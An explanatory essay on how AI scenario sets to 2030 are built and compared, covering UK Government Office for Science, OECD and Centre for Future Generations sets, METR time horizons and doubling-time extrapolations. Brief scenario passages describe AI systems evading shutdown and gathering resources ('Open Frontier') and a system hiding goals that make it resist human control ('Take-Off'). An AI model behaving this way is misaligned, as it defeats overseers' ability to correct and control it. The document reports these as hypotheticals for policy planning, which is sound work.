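# Scenario sets for future AI capability and compute: how they are built, used, compared and replaced

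## What a scenario set is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, not a claim that it will happen. A scenario set is a handful of scenarios that one team builds by one method to cover the range of futures it considers plausible. Governments, international bodies and research groups now write sets about artificial intelligence, often looking ahead to 2030. Officials use them to stress-test a policy by checking where it would fail in each scenario. The main examples here are two official sets. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) contains four, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries.

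The practice began in military planning. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might start and unfold. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up the method. Pierre Wack, who led the work there, recounted in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 how his team had prepared managers for a jump in the oil price before one came in 1973. Since 2010, climate researchers have developed a shared framework that pairs five accounts of how societies might develop with several paths for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Well over a thousand studies have drawn on those accounts, which makes their results easier to compare. The UK office has a similar aim on a smaller scale,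 which is for departments to plan from one common baseline.

### One claim, written two ways

A forecast states what someone expects, usually with a probability or a range. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance (an invented figure) that by the end of 2030 an AI system will complete software tasks that take a skilled person a month, at least half the time. Once the date arrives, anyone can score the forecast. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This forecast would score 0.36 if such a system exists and 0.16 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A single score is little evidence of skill, but an average over a hundred forecasts separates good forecasters from bad ones.

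Much the same claim appears in the OECD set as part of a scenario. In "Progress Continues", AI systems in 2030 can perform many professional tasks in digital environments that might take a human a month. They still learn poorly from experience after release, and people still set their broad directions and limits. In the other three scenarios, the systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 ("Progress Stalls"), handle well-scoped tasks that take hours or days ("Progress Slows"), or match or surpass humans at cognitive work ("Progress Accelerates"). Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give none a probability.

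A scenario set is wrong only if events fall outside the whole range it covers, so AI systems that manage only day-long tasks in 2030 would not refute a set whose range includes that outcome. The wider the range, the harder the set is to refute. The OECD's four scenarios run from a plateau at roughly the 2025 level to machines that broadly exceed human ability, which leaves few outcomes outside that range. It is fairer to judge a set by whether it helps people find the weak points in their plans.

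Extrapolations fall between forecasts and scenarios. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, extended a measured trend and found that it reaches month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That range holds only if the trend continues and carries over to real work. It also depends on the definition of a month. Kwa and colleagues mean 167 working hours, whereas the OECD chart of task lengths stops at 43,830 minutes, a full calendar month of about 730 hours. Going from the first length to the second takes about two more doublings.

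A trajectory is narrower than a scenario because it follows a single quantity, such as capability or compute, over time. Builders often describe it by how long the quantity takes to double, called its doubling time. The Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios under three capability trajectories. Two scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", share the first trajectory, in which AI progress slows after 2028 and capability gets the lowest score on the office's scale. But in "Slow Burn" few organisations give AI much autonomy and defenders mostly keep pace with attackers, while in "Open Frontier" freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best proprietary ones, and both adoption and misuse spread. A policy on open models could therefore work in one scenario and fail in the other, even though capability is the same in both. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation,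 makes the same distinction in a white paper for European decision-makers, which projects capability over 36 months and states that these projections are not full scenarios.

### Compute

The trajectories in these sets mostly concern compute, which is the computing power developers put into a system, and capability, which is what the resulting system can do.

Engineers count compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. As an illustration, suppose 10,000 chips each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second and run at full speed for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

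$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. FLOP alone is the total for a job.

Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, which means gradually adjusting its many numerical parameters as it processes data. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time someone runs it. According to Hobbs and colleagues, most progress in generative AI from 2012 to 2023 came from larger models, more training compute and more data. With OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, developers also began deliberately using more inference compute so that a model could work through a problem in steps before answering. A trajectory for training compute alone therefore misses part of what now drives performance. Inference compute also limits how widely people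 can use AI, and the Government Office for Science warns that the compute, energy and infrastructure needed for mass use could become a serious constraint in many futures.

Scenario builders who project compute must also decide how much capability it will produce. They can use scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as parameters, data and training compute grow. Hobbs and colleagues stress that these laws are patterns in past data and could weaken, and they describe a break in the pattern as one way to reach the "Progress Stalls" scenario.

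### Capability

The simplest measure of capability is the score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks. Scores are better for comparing models from the same year than for describing capability in 2030, because once models reach the maximum score, the benchmark can't measure further improvement. Researchers built one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, from tasks that language models had done badly on, and within a few years models had reached its ceiling. Benchmark tasks also tend to be short and clearly specified, with answers that a computer can check, unlike much professional work.

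Rating scales avoid the ceiling by relying on judgement. The OECD uses nine, from language to robotic intelligence, each running from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The Government Office for Science also scores from 1 to 5, but its end points mark the extremes it considers plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 on its scale means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so readers can't compare its scores with the OECD's.

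The third measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It expresses capability as a length of task, and the length is the time a skilled human needs. In the original study Kwa and colleagues assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software. One that takes three seconds is to pick out which of four files is a shell script; a nine-minute one is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation; an eight-hour one is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times. (For 21 tasks they estimated the time themselves.) AI agents, meaning models with tools and a program that lets them act in steps, then tried each task about eight times. To each agent's results the researchers fitted a curve:

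$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the agent's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

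METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, and Hobbs and colleagues report an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve. With natural logarithms, $\beta$ is about 0.83, which implies success about 90% of the time on a ten-minute task and about 26% on an eight-hour one. Because both points lie on the same curve, the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure, a weakness that METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the limits of the measure. The curve also hides variation between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

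A two-hour horizon means that an AI has an even chance of completing a task that would take a human two hours. People often misread it as the length of time the AI can work alone, but when the AI succeeds it usually finishes much faster. The human is a newcomer to the project, closer to a freelancer in the first week than to the engineer who wrote the code. The horizon can be very different outside software, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

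The error bars are wide too. On the first version of the task suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) later released a larger suite of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or longer, and METR had timed humans on only five of those 31. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The month-long tasks in "Progress Continues" are at least ten times longer than that, so a scenario writer who uses them is describing capabilities that nobody has yet measured reliably.

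### What every builder has to decide

The builder of a scenario set first chooses which factors will vary between scenarios. The UK office varies six "critical uncertainties", its term for factors that are both highly important and hard to predict: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The OECD scenarios differ mainly in how fast capability advances, and each has two variants for uneven progress, such as a stall in which simple AI agents still improve. The UK set suits a ministry that wants to know what happens to jobs or alliances, since users of the OECD set must work out those consequences themselves.

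The number of scenarios is a compromise between coverage and readability. Even six factors with two outcomes each give 64 combinations, too many for a policy team to read, so builders keep a few that contrast sharply.

If a scenario already includes the government's response, using it to test that response counts the response twice. The UK office therefore leaves out all intervention by the UK government, much as the climate researchers left climate policy out of their five societal accounts. This makes the office's scenarios somewhat less realistic. The office notes that public distrust could do much to hold back adoption, particularly if it led to significant government intervention, which its scenarios exclude. Hobbs and colleagues include policy as a possible cause, so governments deliberately slowing AI progress is one way to reach "Progress Stalls" in their set.

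Neither team attaches probabilities to its scenarios, and planners and forecasters disagree about whether to do so. Probabilities would be hard to assign to the UK scenarios anyway, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of several, and percentages that add up to 100 require outcomes that exclude one another. Hobbs and colleagues still give some sense of likelihood by reporting that the experts they consulted mostly expected something like "Progress Slows" or "Progress Continues", though these experts thought a much wider range possible.

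### The three dates of a set

Three dates matter for reading a scenario set. The evidence cut-off is the date after which the builders considered no new evidence. The publication date is when readers could first use the set. The target year is the year the scenarios describe.

| Set | Evidence | Publication | Target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first set | 2023 | April 2025 | 2030 |
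| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | up to October 2025 | February 2026 | 2030 |
| Government Office for Science, second set | includes measurements from February 2026 | June 2026 | 2030 |

The gap between the first two dates can be long. The UK office wrote its first set in 2023 and published it about two years later. AI can change a lot in that time. According to METR figures that the office cites, the 50% horizon on software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Some builders try to narrow the gap by revising their scenarios as they work. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, revised its scenarios to reflect major developments from August 2024 until April 2025, which it declared its official cut-off.

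Some of the evidence in a set can also be older than its cut-off date. Hobbs and colleagues published the OECD paper on 3 February 2026 with information up to October 2025, but its starting scores on the nine scales describe the systems of late 2024. By October 2026, eight months after publication, those scores were nearly two years old.

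## Sets built by combining expert judgements in workshops

The UK Government Office for Science built both of its scenario sets from expert judgements, which its staff combined using morphological analysis. In this technique, an analyst lists the factors that matter and possible outcomes for each, then discards inconsistent combinations of outcomes. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s and used it to search for new kinds of jet engine.

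### From 32 combinations to five

More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments contributed to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The team began with 27 narrow uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would improve themselves and whether chips would stay scarce, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

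| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Systems improve gradually and answer requests under human oversight | Systems reach an early form of general intelligence, set their own goals and improve themselves |
| Access | Large companies own most systems, which need a lot of compute | Start-ups and open-source developers compete, using less compute |
| Safety | Safety methods lag behind AI development | Safety methods keep pace, and people can interpret how models work |
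| Use | AI plays little part in daily life, and the public distrusts it | AI plays a large part in daily life, and the public welcomes it |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Two outcomes on each of five axes give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. The office called limiting each axis to two outcomes unrealistically binary, but it needed this simplification to reach a manageable number of combinations. It restored the detail when it wrote the stories.

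The team then compared each extreme with every extreme on the other axes. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair of axes has four pairings of extremes, so the team had 40 pairings to judge. Each pairing fixes two axes and leaves three free, so rejecting one removes $2^3 = 8$ of the 32 combinations.

One example is the most attractive combination, which has high capability, open access, good safety, wide use and close cooperation. The experts thought that high capability fitted best with controlled access, because the most advanced systems would probably need data and compute that only large firms could afford. That counts against pairing high capability with open access but doesn't rule it out, since one of the final five scenarios, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", scores 5 out of 5 on both. High capability is also hard to combine with good safety, because safety measures and regulation tend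 to lag behind, yet "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scores 4 on capability and 5 on safety. High capability with close cooperation looks less defensible. The experts expected very capable systems to set off something like an arms race, and the three most capable of the final scenarios all score 1 or 2 on cooperation. Rejecting that pairing would remove the attractive combination and seven others. The attractive combination was unlikely to be chosen anyway, because the office deliberately left out largely benign futures.

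The checks left 13 of the 32 combinations. Four rules are enough to do this. Suppose we put the five axes in a row, mark one extreme of each, and forbid any two neighbouring axes from both taking their marked extreme. That leaves 13 combinations. The office may have used more rules, but a few judgements about pairs can remove more than half of the combinations.

Experts then voted on the 13 combinations to help the office choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. They did not rank them by likelihood. In the last stage, the team wrote up each chosen combination as a full story.

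### The June 2026 scenarios

The Government Office for Science used the same method for its second set but rewrote the evidence and made labour displacement a separate, sixth uncertainty. It does not report a new shortlist or vote. An annex describes the three capability trajectories separately so that readers can compare them.

On the first trajectory, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. Progress has slowed because of limits on compute, weaknesses in current model designs, or a lack of good data for specialised work. Even so, AI systems write nearly all code, and they complete tasks that would take an experienced person days in fields where a computer can check the answer. They do well-defined jobs about as well as a competent human assistant. They remain weak at open-ended work and original ideas, retain little of what they learn after release, and occasionally need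 a person to step in. Robots do precise, repetitive work in factories.

In the second trajectory, AI systems match the average human at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. People set the direction, and the systems carry out projects that could take an experienced human a month or longer. They write all code, maintain working relationships by email, and improve through fairly regular automated retraining. They also automate much of AI research, though with diminishing returns as compute and good data run short.

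In the third scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Automated AI research has led to rapid self-improvement. The systems learn continuously, pursue goals over any length of time, and coordinate with one another too fast for people to oversee. They discover hundreds of new drugs, although clinical trials remain a bottleneck.

These descriptions draw on many sources, including METR's time horizons, but the office says they aren't a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark. The step from measured performance on software tasks to a claim such as "most of what a remote worker does" relies on expert judgement.

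The narratives give each scenario the following scores. A high score for displacement means that AI replaces many workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
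| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough, and the office doesn't always apply them consistently. For example, it gives "Slow Burn" a 2 for access in its comparison with the 2023 set.

"Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both include a fall in AI company valuations in 2028. In "Slow Burn", developers respond by turning existing models into products, and firms adopt AI about as quickly as an earlier generation adopted electricity. In "Open Frontier", businesses short of compute switch to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese systems become the default outside the US and Europe. AI systems can run cyberattacks that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown.

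"Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" share the second trajectory but differ in what happens to workers. In "Augmented Growth", compute shortages, law and social expectations keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mostly use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies supply the systems most users rely on, and an AI replacement costs far less than an employee. UK unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. They spend less, which cancels almost all of the economic growth AI would otherwise have brought, and much of the profit goes abroad.

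In "Take-Off", an American public–private partnership controls the most advanced AI, and the public gets systems that are about six months behind. During training, the leading system acquired goals that make it resist human control, and it hides these goals. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing a race with China. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, while unemployment exceeds recession levels.

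### Leaving out the UK government

The rule against including UK government intervention dates from the first set, which the Government Office for Science called "policy off". In the 2026 scenario "Transformation Economy", for example, half of displaced workers find new jobs without a new government programme, so a ministry can ask how much a retraining scheme would raise that share.

The 2023 scenarios left out government action. This left little room for a good outcome, because most of the experts thought one would require such action. All five scenarios presented difficult problems, and the office acknowledged that it was implausible for a UK government to do nothing until 2030.

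Other governments can act in the Government Office for Science's scenarios. In "Take-Off", for example, the US government takes control of access to frontier AI. "Augmented Growth" comes close to breaking the rule, because in it the EU and the Five Eyes countries agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A department deciding whether the UK should join such an agreement therefore can't use this scenario as a neutral starting point.

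### The Centre for Future Generations set

Between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations used the same technique, but with narrower definitions, to build *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. Its staff listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research, then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. They dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

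Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question, and most have a measurable threshold. "Automated AI R&D" means AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. "Powerful open-weight models" means anyone can download a model trained with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP. The UK extremes each combine several conditions, so an expert who expects many start-ups but high compute costs has no obvious place on the 2023 access axis. Narrow questions avoid that problem, and people can check the answers later.

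Nine yes-or-no questions give $2^9 = 512$ combinations. Staff looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Some exclusions follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, an American developer that is at least a year ahead of every competitor can't also be less than a year ahead of its closest Chinese rival.

Other exclusions rest on assumptions about politics. Staff discarded combinations that paired an escalating US–China race with no automated AI research, because they thought AI would probably not become a national security priority until it began to speed up its own development. This judgement alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations, and it now looks open to doubt. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that growing capability was already driving arms-race dynamics, although it still treated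 the full automation of AI research as a future step.

The Centre for Future Generations excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. Staff considered such futures plausible, but they thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. A reader who assumes the set covers everything that could happen will therefore overestimate how often open models lead to large-scale misuse.

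Staff grouped the surviving combinations into about ten stories and drafted each story year by year. They asked 20 experts from universities, civil society and government for comments, and excluded people with direct ties to the AI industry. The experts saw drafts in September 2024 and joined structured discussions in November. Some who missed those discussions commented between January and April 2025.

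Staff had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, wary stand-off between several powers was also plausible, so both outcomes became endings of the "Arms Race" scenario. Staff also revised an ending of the "Take-off" scenario after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive open-weight model in January 2025. The structured discussions were already over by then, so later events like this one got less scrutiny.

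The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five core scenarios, each with two endings. Three of these are "Plateau", "Big AI" and "Diplomacy". The five scenarios differ in whether automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control advanced AI.

The paired endings show how much can depend on a single event. In "Plateau", a leading company begins a training run in 2027 that uses five times more compute than any public model. In the ending "A bright winter", the new system is only modestly better. AI share prices collapse, and people keep using cheap, useful tools that run on their own devices. In "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds, and a rival soon releases the weights of a comparable model. Outsiders break its safeguards in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

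These stories include government decisions. In both endings of "Big AI", the US restricts open-weight models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Europe develops a competitive alternative in one ending, but in the other it still depends on American firms when they begin to suspend their services. Including such decisions helps readers see how one government's choice affects another, but it also introduces the double counting that the UK office avoids.

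Staff derived the numbers from the stories. For instance, they assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would initially grow 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold in "Take-off", and then more slowly. They advise readers to compare the paths rather than rely on any single figure.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

The main advantage of these methods is that they show how factors affect one another. In "Open Frontier", conflict in East Asia makes compute scarce, which pushes businesses towards cheaper open-weight models. The leading developers' valuations fall, as does spending on safety research. Criminals can strip the safeguards from the open models, and attackers gain an advantage over defenders. People are less secure in this future than in "Augmented Growth", even though AI progress has slowed and AI is far less capable. Someone who extended a single trend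 in capability would miss this possibility.

But the participants decide which interactions count as plausible, and AI experts disagree widely. The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI*, a companion paper to the first set, reports that experts consulted in 2023 gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at most cognitive tasks) ranging from 2025 to 2070, while others said it would never arrive. Several people at leading AI companies considered some form of it possible within five to ten years. A workshop of people with that view would probably set the upper limit for 2030 much higher than a workshop of sceptics would.

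Leaving out the companies avoids a conflict of interest but gives up some inside knowledge. The Government Office for Science noted that many of those who expected general intelligence soon had a commercial interest in it, but that independent experts generally couldn't examine how the models worked. The Centre for Future Generations left the companies out. The Government Office for Science made the opposite choice in 2026, when 13 government bodies took part in its workshops and its outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM.

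Some people also contributed to more than one set. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD scenarios, advised both the Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Agreement between these sets is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between sets from groups that had never spoken to each other.

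Members of the public had less influence than the experts. In 2023, the Government Office for Science commissioned a small study of public opinion, in which participants ranked safety above capability. But the researchers asked them about the five finished scenarios, so they could not influence which futures were included. Experts voting for "interesting" futures probably favour dramatic ones, though a dull future could be just as likely and just as useful for finding a weak point in a plan.

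Assuming links between factors can leave some futures out of a scenario set. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that higher capability leads to higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. Every 2026 scenario that scores 3 or more on capability scores 4 or 5 on adoption, so the set has no future in which AI can do most remote work but few organisations adopt it.

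Some of the office's own evidence points towards such a future, since adoption has risen along with capability but has so far lagged well behind it. Business adoption in the UK more than doubled after late 2023, yet in 2026 only about one firm in four used AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. The office also cites research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that people use AI for only a fraction of the work it could feasibly do.

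The office acknowledges this limitation. It accepts that AI could be highly capable but little used if access is restricted or if law, culture or working practices get in the way, and that it would then displace fewer workers. The office also says that the effect of automation on productivity is uncertain and that further modelling is under way. The scenarios have no separate axis for effects on society such as loneliness and inequality, and the office suggests that policymakers develop these further. It also concedes that experts developed and reviewed the first set quickly, in time for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and may have missed some evidence.

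The office also overrides its assumed links when it has a specific reason to. According to its evidence annex, organisations are likely to give secure AI systems more autonomy, which leads to more job losses. Yet the "Take-Off" scenario has the lowest security score and the highest displacement score, because competition leads people to hand over control despite the danger. The office could have made a similar exception to the link between capability and adoption.

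A department that wants to test its plans against the missing scenario can build it by combining the second capability trajectory with the account of adoption in "Slow Burn". It would then have to work out for itself what that combination means for jobs, security and relations between countries, as the expert workshops did for the other five scenarios.

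## Sets built by extending measured trends in capability

Workshop teams settle the pace of progress by judgement, whereas Hobbs and colleagues extended measured rates of progress to mid-2030 under four different assumptions. They also drew on published research, interviews with nine specialists (Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among them) and comments from the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. The extrapolations supplement these sources and give each scenario concrete numbers. Their report is a working paper, so it doesn't represent the official views of the OECD or its members. But the OECD offers it as a baseline for analysing future developments, and says it contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

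### Nine scores and eight variants

Every scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of the nine OECD scales. "Progress Stalls" keeps the scores of late 2024.

| Indicator | Late 2024 and "Stalls" | "Slows" | "Continues" | "Accelerates" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
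| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scores are whole numbers, so a system can improve a good deal without moving up a level. In "Progress Slows", five of the nine scores stay at their late-2024 levels, even though the scenario describes systems clearly more capable than those of 2025. The table also can't show whether the gains of 2025, such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, would have raised any score.

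The four main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at their current relative rates, but the variants drop this assumption. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of "Progress Stalls", problem solving rises from 2 to 3, but only for limited tasks such as coding and mathematics. In "Simple AI Agents", metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own reasoning) rises from 2 to 3, and agents can do simple computer tasks with acceptable reliability. The variants of "Progress Slows" are "Simple Robots", which raises both physical scores to 3, and "Socially-Limited AI", which lowers social interaction to 2.

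In "Forgetful AI", a variant of "Progress Continues", memory drops from 4 to 3, and problem solving and social interaction each drop one level because both depend on remembering context. "Digital-Only AI" lowers vision and both physical scores by one. The last two variants go beyond "Progress Accelerates". "Artificial General Intelligence" scores 5 on every scale, and "Superintelligence" exceeds 5 on all but the two physical scales.

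Hobbs and colleagues also give each of the four main scenarios a historical precedent whose curve has much the same shape. Airliners got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after its golden era. Computer chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020.

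### One formula for four curves

Hobbs and colleagues describe their curves in words and a chart, but a single formula reproduces three of them. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete takes $d$ months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before. The time $T$ needed for $n$ doublings is then

$$T = d + dr + dr^2 + \dots + dr^{\,n-1} = \frac{d\,(1-r^n)}{1-r}.$$

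To get the right-hand side, multiply the sum by $r$ and subtract the result from the original sum. Everything cancels except the first term and $dr^n$. When $r = 1$, the doublings all take equally long and $T = nd$. For other values of $r$, solving for $n$ gives the number of doublings that fit into $T$ months:

$$n = \frac{\ln\!\big(1-(1-r)\,T/d\big)}{\ln r}.$$

After $n$ doublings, a starting horizon $h_0$ grows to $h_0 \times 2^n$. Hobbs and colleagues set $r$, which scales the doubling time, to 1 for "Progress Continues", 1.3 for "Progress Slows" and 0.9 for "Progress Accelerates". In "Progress Stalls", the horizon doubles once and then stops growing.

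The following figures are calculated from those assumptions and do not appear in the paper by Hobbs and colleagues. The starting point is GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, and $d$ is the OECD's 7 months for software. Mid-2030 is 58 months later. For "Progress Continues", $n = 58/7 \approx 8.29$, and $2^{8.29}$ is about 312. Multiplying by 26 minutes gives about 8,100 minutes, or 135 hours.

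| Scenario | $r$ | Doublings in 58 months | 80% horizon in mid-2030 | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | none | 1 | 52 minutes | none |
| Progress Slows | 1.3 | 4.76 | 12 hours | 24 months |
| Progress Continues | 1 | 8.29 | 135 hours | 7 months |
| Progress Accelerates | 0.9 | 16.74 | 47,000 hours | 1.2 months |

As a check, putting 4.76 and 16.74 back into the first formula gives 58 months in both cases. At 167 working hours a month, 135 hours is a little over three weeks of full-time work, and 47,000 hours is more than 23 years.

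In the last column, the next doubling after $T$ months takes $d-(1-r)T$ months. With $r = 1.3$, each month adds 0.3 months to the doubling time, which reaches two years by mid-2030. The horizon keeps growing, but eventually as a power of time (roughly $T^{2.6}$), which is much slower than exponential growth.

With $r = 0.9$, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 7 months, the second 6.3, the third 5.67 and so on, and the infinite series sums to $7/(1-0.9) = 70$ months. The formula therefore gives an infinite horizon after 70 months, in June 2031. With any $r$ below 1 and a first doubling of $d$ months, this happens after $d/(1-r)$ months.

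An infinite horizon could mean that AI can handle tasks of any length, which is how Hobbs and colleagues describe digital work in "Progress Accelerates", or it could equally mean that the formula no longer applies. They avoid the problem by ending their curves at 43,830 minutes, or one calendar month, because they think task length isn't a useful measure beyond that. The accelerating curve reaches this limit in mid-2029, and they report anything longer as "more than one month".

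The figures given for each scenario are 50% horizons. For software in mid-2030, these are 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and more than a month. The days appear to be 24-hour days, because eight doublings from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes give 585 hours, which is 24 such days but 73 eight-hour working days. Reading "24 days" as working days therefore underestimates the projection by a factor of three. The text also once gives the 137-minute horizon as 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.

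### How much depends on r

Hobbs and colleagues chose the values of $r$ to illustrate broad possibilities, and they call the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary". They tested other speed-ups and found that the top scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 if the doubling time stayed constant.

They don't say what task length counts as arrival, but about 20 doublings from 26 minutes fits all three dates. Counting from August 2025, 20 doublings take 23 months when $r$ is 0.7 (ending in July 2027), 106 months when it is 0.97 (June 2034) and 140 months when it is 1 (April 2037). With the OECD's own 0.9, they take just over 61 months and end in autumn 2030. A 10% speed-up instead of a 3% one therefore brings the top scenario forward by almost four years.

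Twenty doublings also turn 26 minutes into 454,000 hours, which is more than two centuries of one person's full-time work. If this reconstruction is right, the arrival dates depend on task lengths thousands of times greater than any people have timed. The dates show how sensitive the curve is to $r$, but they are poor evidence about when AI would match people.

### How much depends on d

The first doubling time, $d$, comes from measurements, which disagree. Kwa and colleagues put it at 207 days in March 2025, using models released since 2019. In January 2026, METR put it at 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as about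 3.6 months, a figure taken from the news site The Information.

The next table applies each estimate from August 2025 onwards, again starting at 26 minutes. METR's doubling times are for the 50% horizon, so using them here assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, as Hobbs and colleagues report it did.

| Source of $d$ | $d$ | Mid-2030, $r = 1.3$ | Mid-2030, $r = 1$ | Infinite when $r = 0.9$ |
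|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | 7 months | 12 hours | 135 hours | June 2031 |
| Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | 12 hours | 160 hours | April 2031 |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 31 hours | 4,900 hours | March 2029 |
| Faisal | 3.6 months | 46 hours | 31,000 hours | August 2028 |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 73 hours | 400,000 hours | January 2028 |

Replacing 7 months with 89 days multiplies the constant-rate result by about 3,000, but the slowing result by only six. A department that plans around "Progress Slows" can therefore mostly ignore the dispute over $d$. For "Progress Continues", the dispute matters more than the choice between that scenario and "Progress Accelerates", because a constant doubling time of 89 days gives a longer horizon in mid-2030 than "Progress Accelerates" does with the OECD's 7 months.

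In the bottom three rows, the accelerating curve becomes infinite before 2030, so it can't describe the world in that year. Those rows may also count the same change twice. If $d$ is short because progress has already sped up, adding an $r$ of 0.9 assumes that progress will keep speeding up at the same proportional rate.

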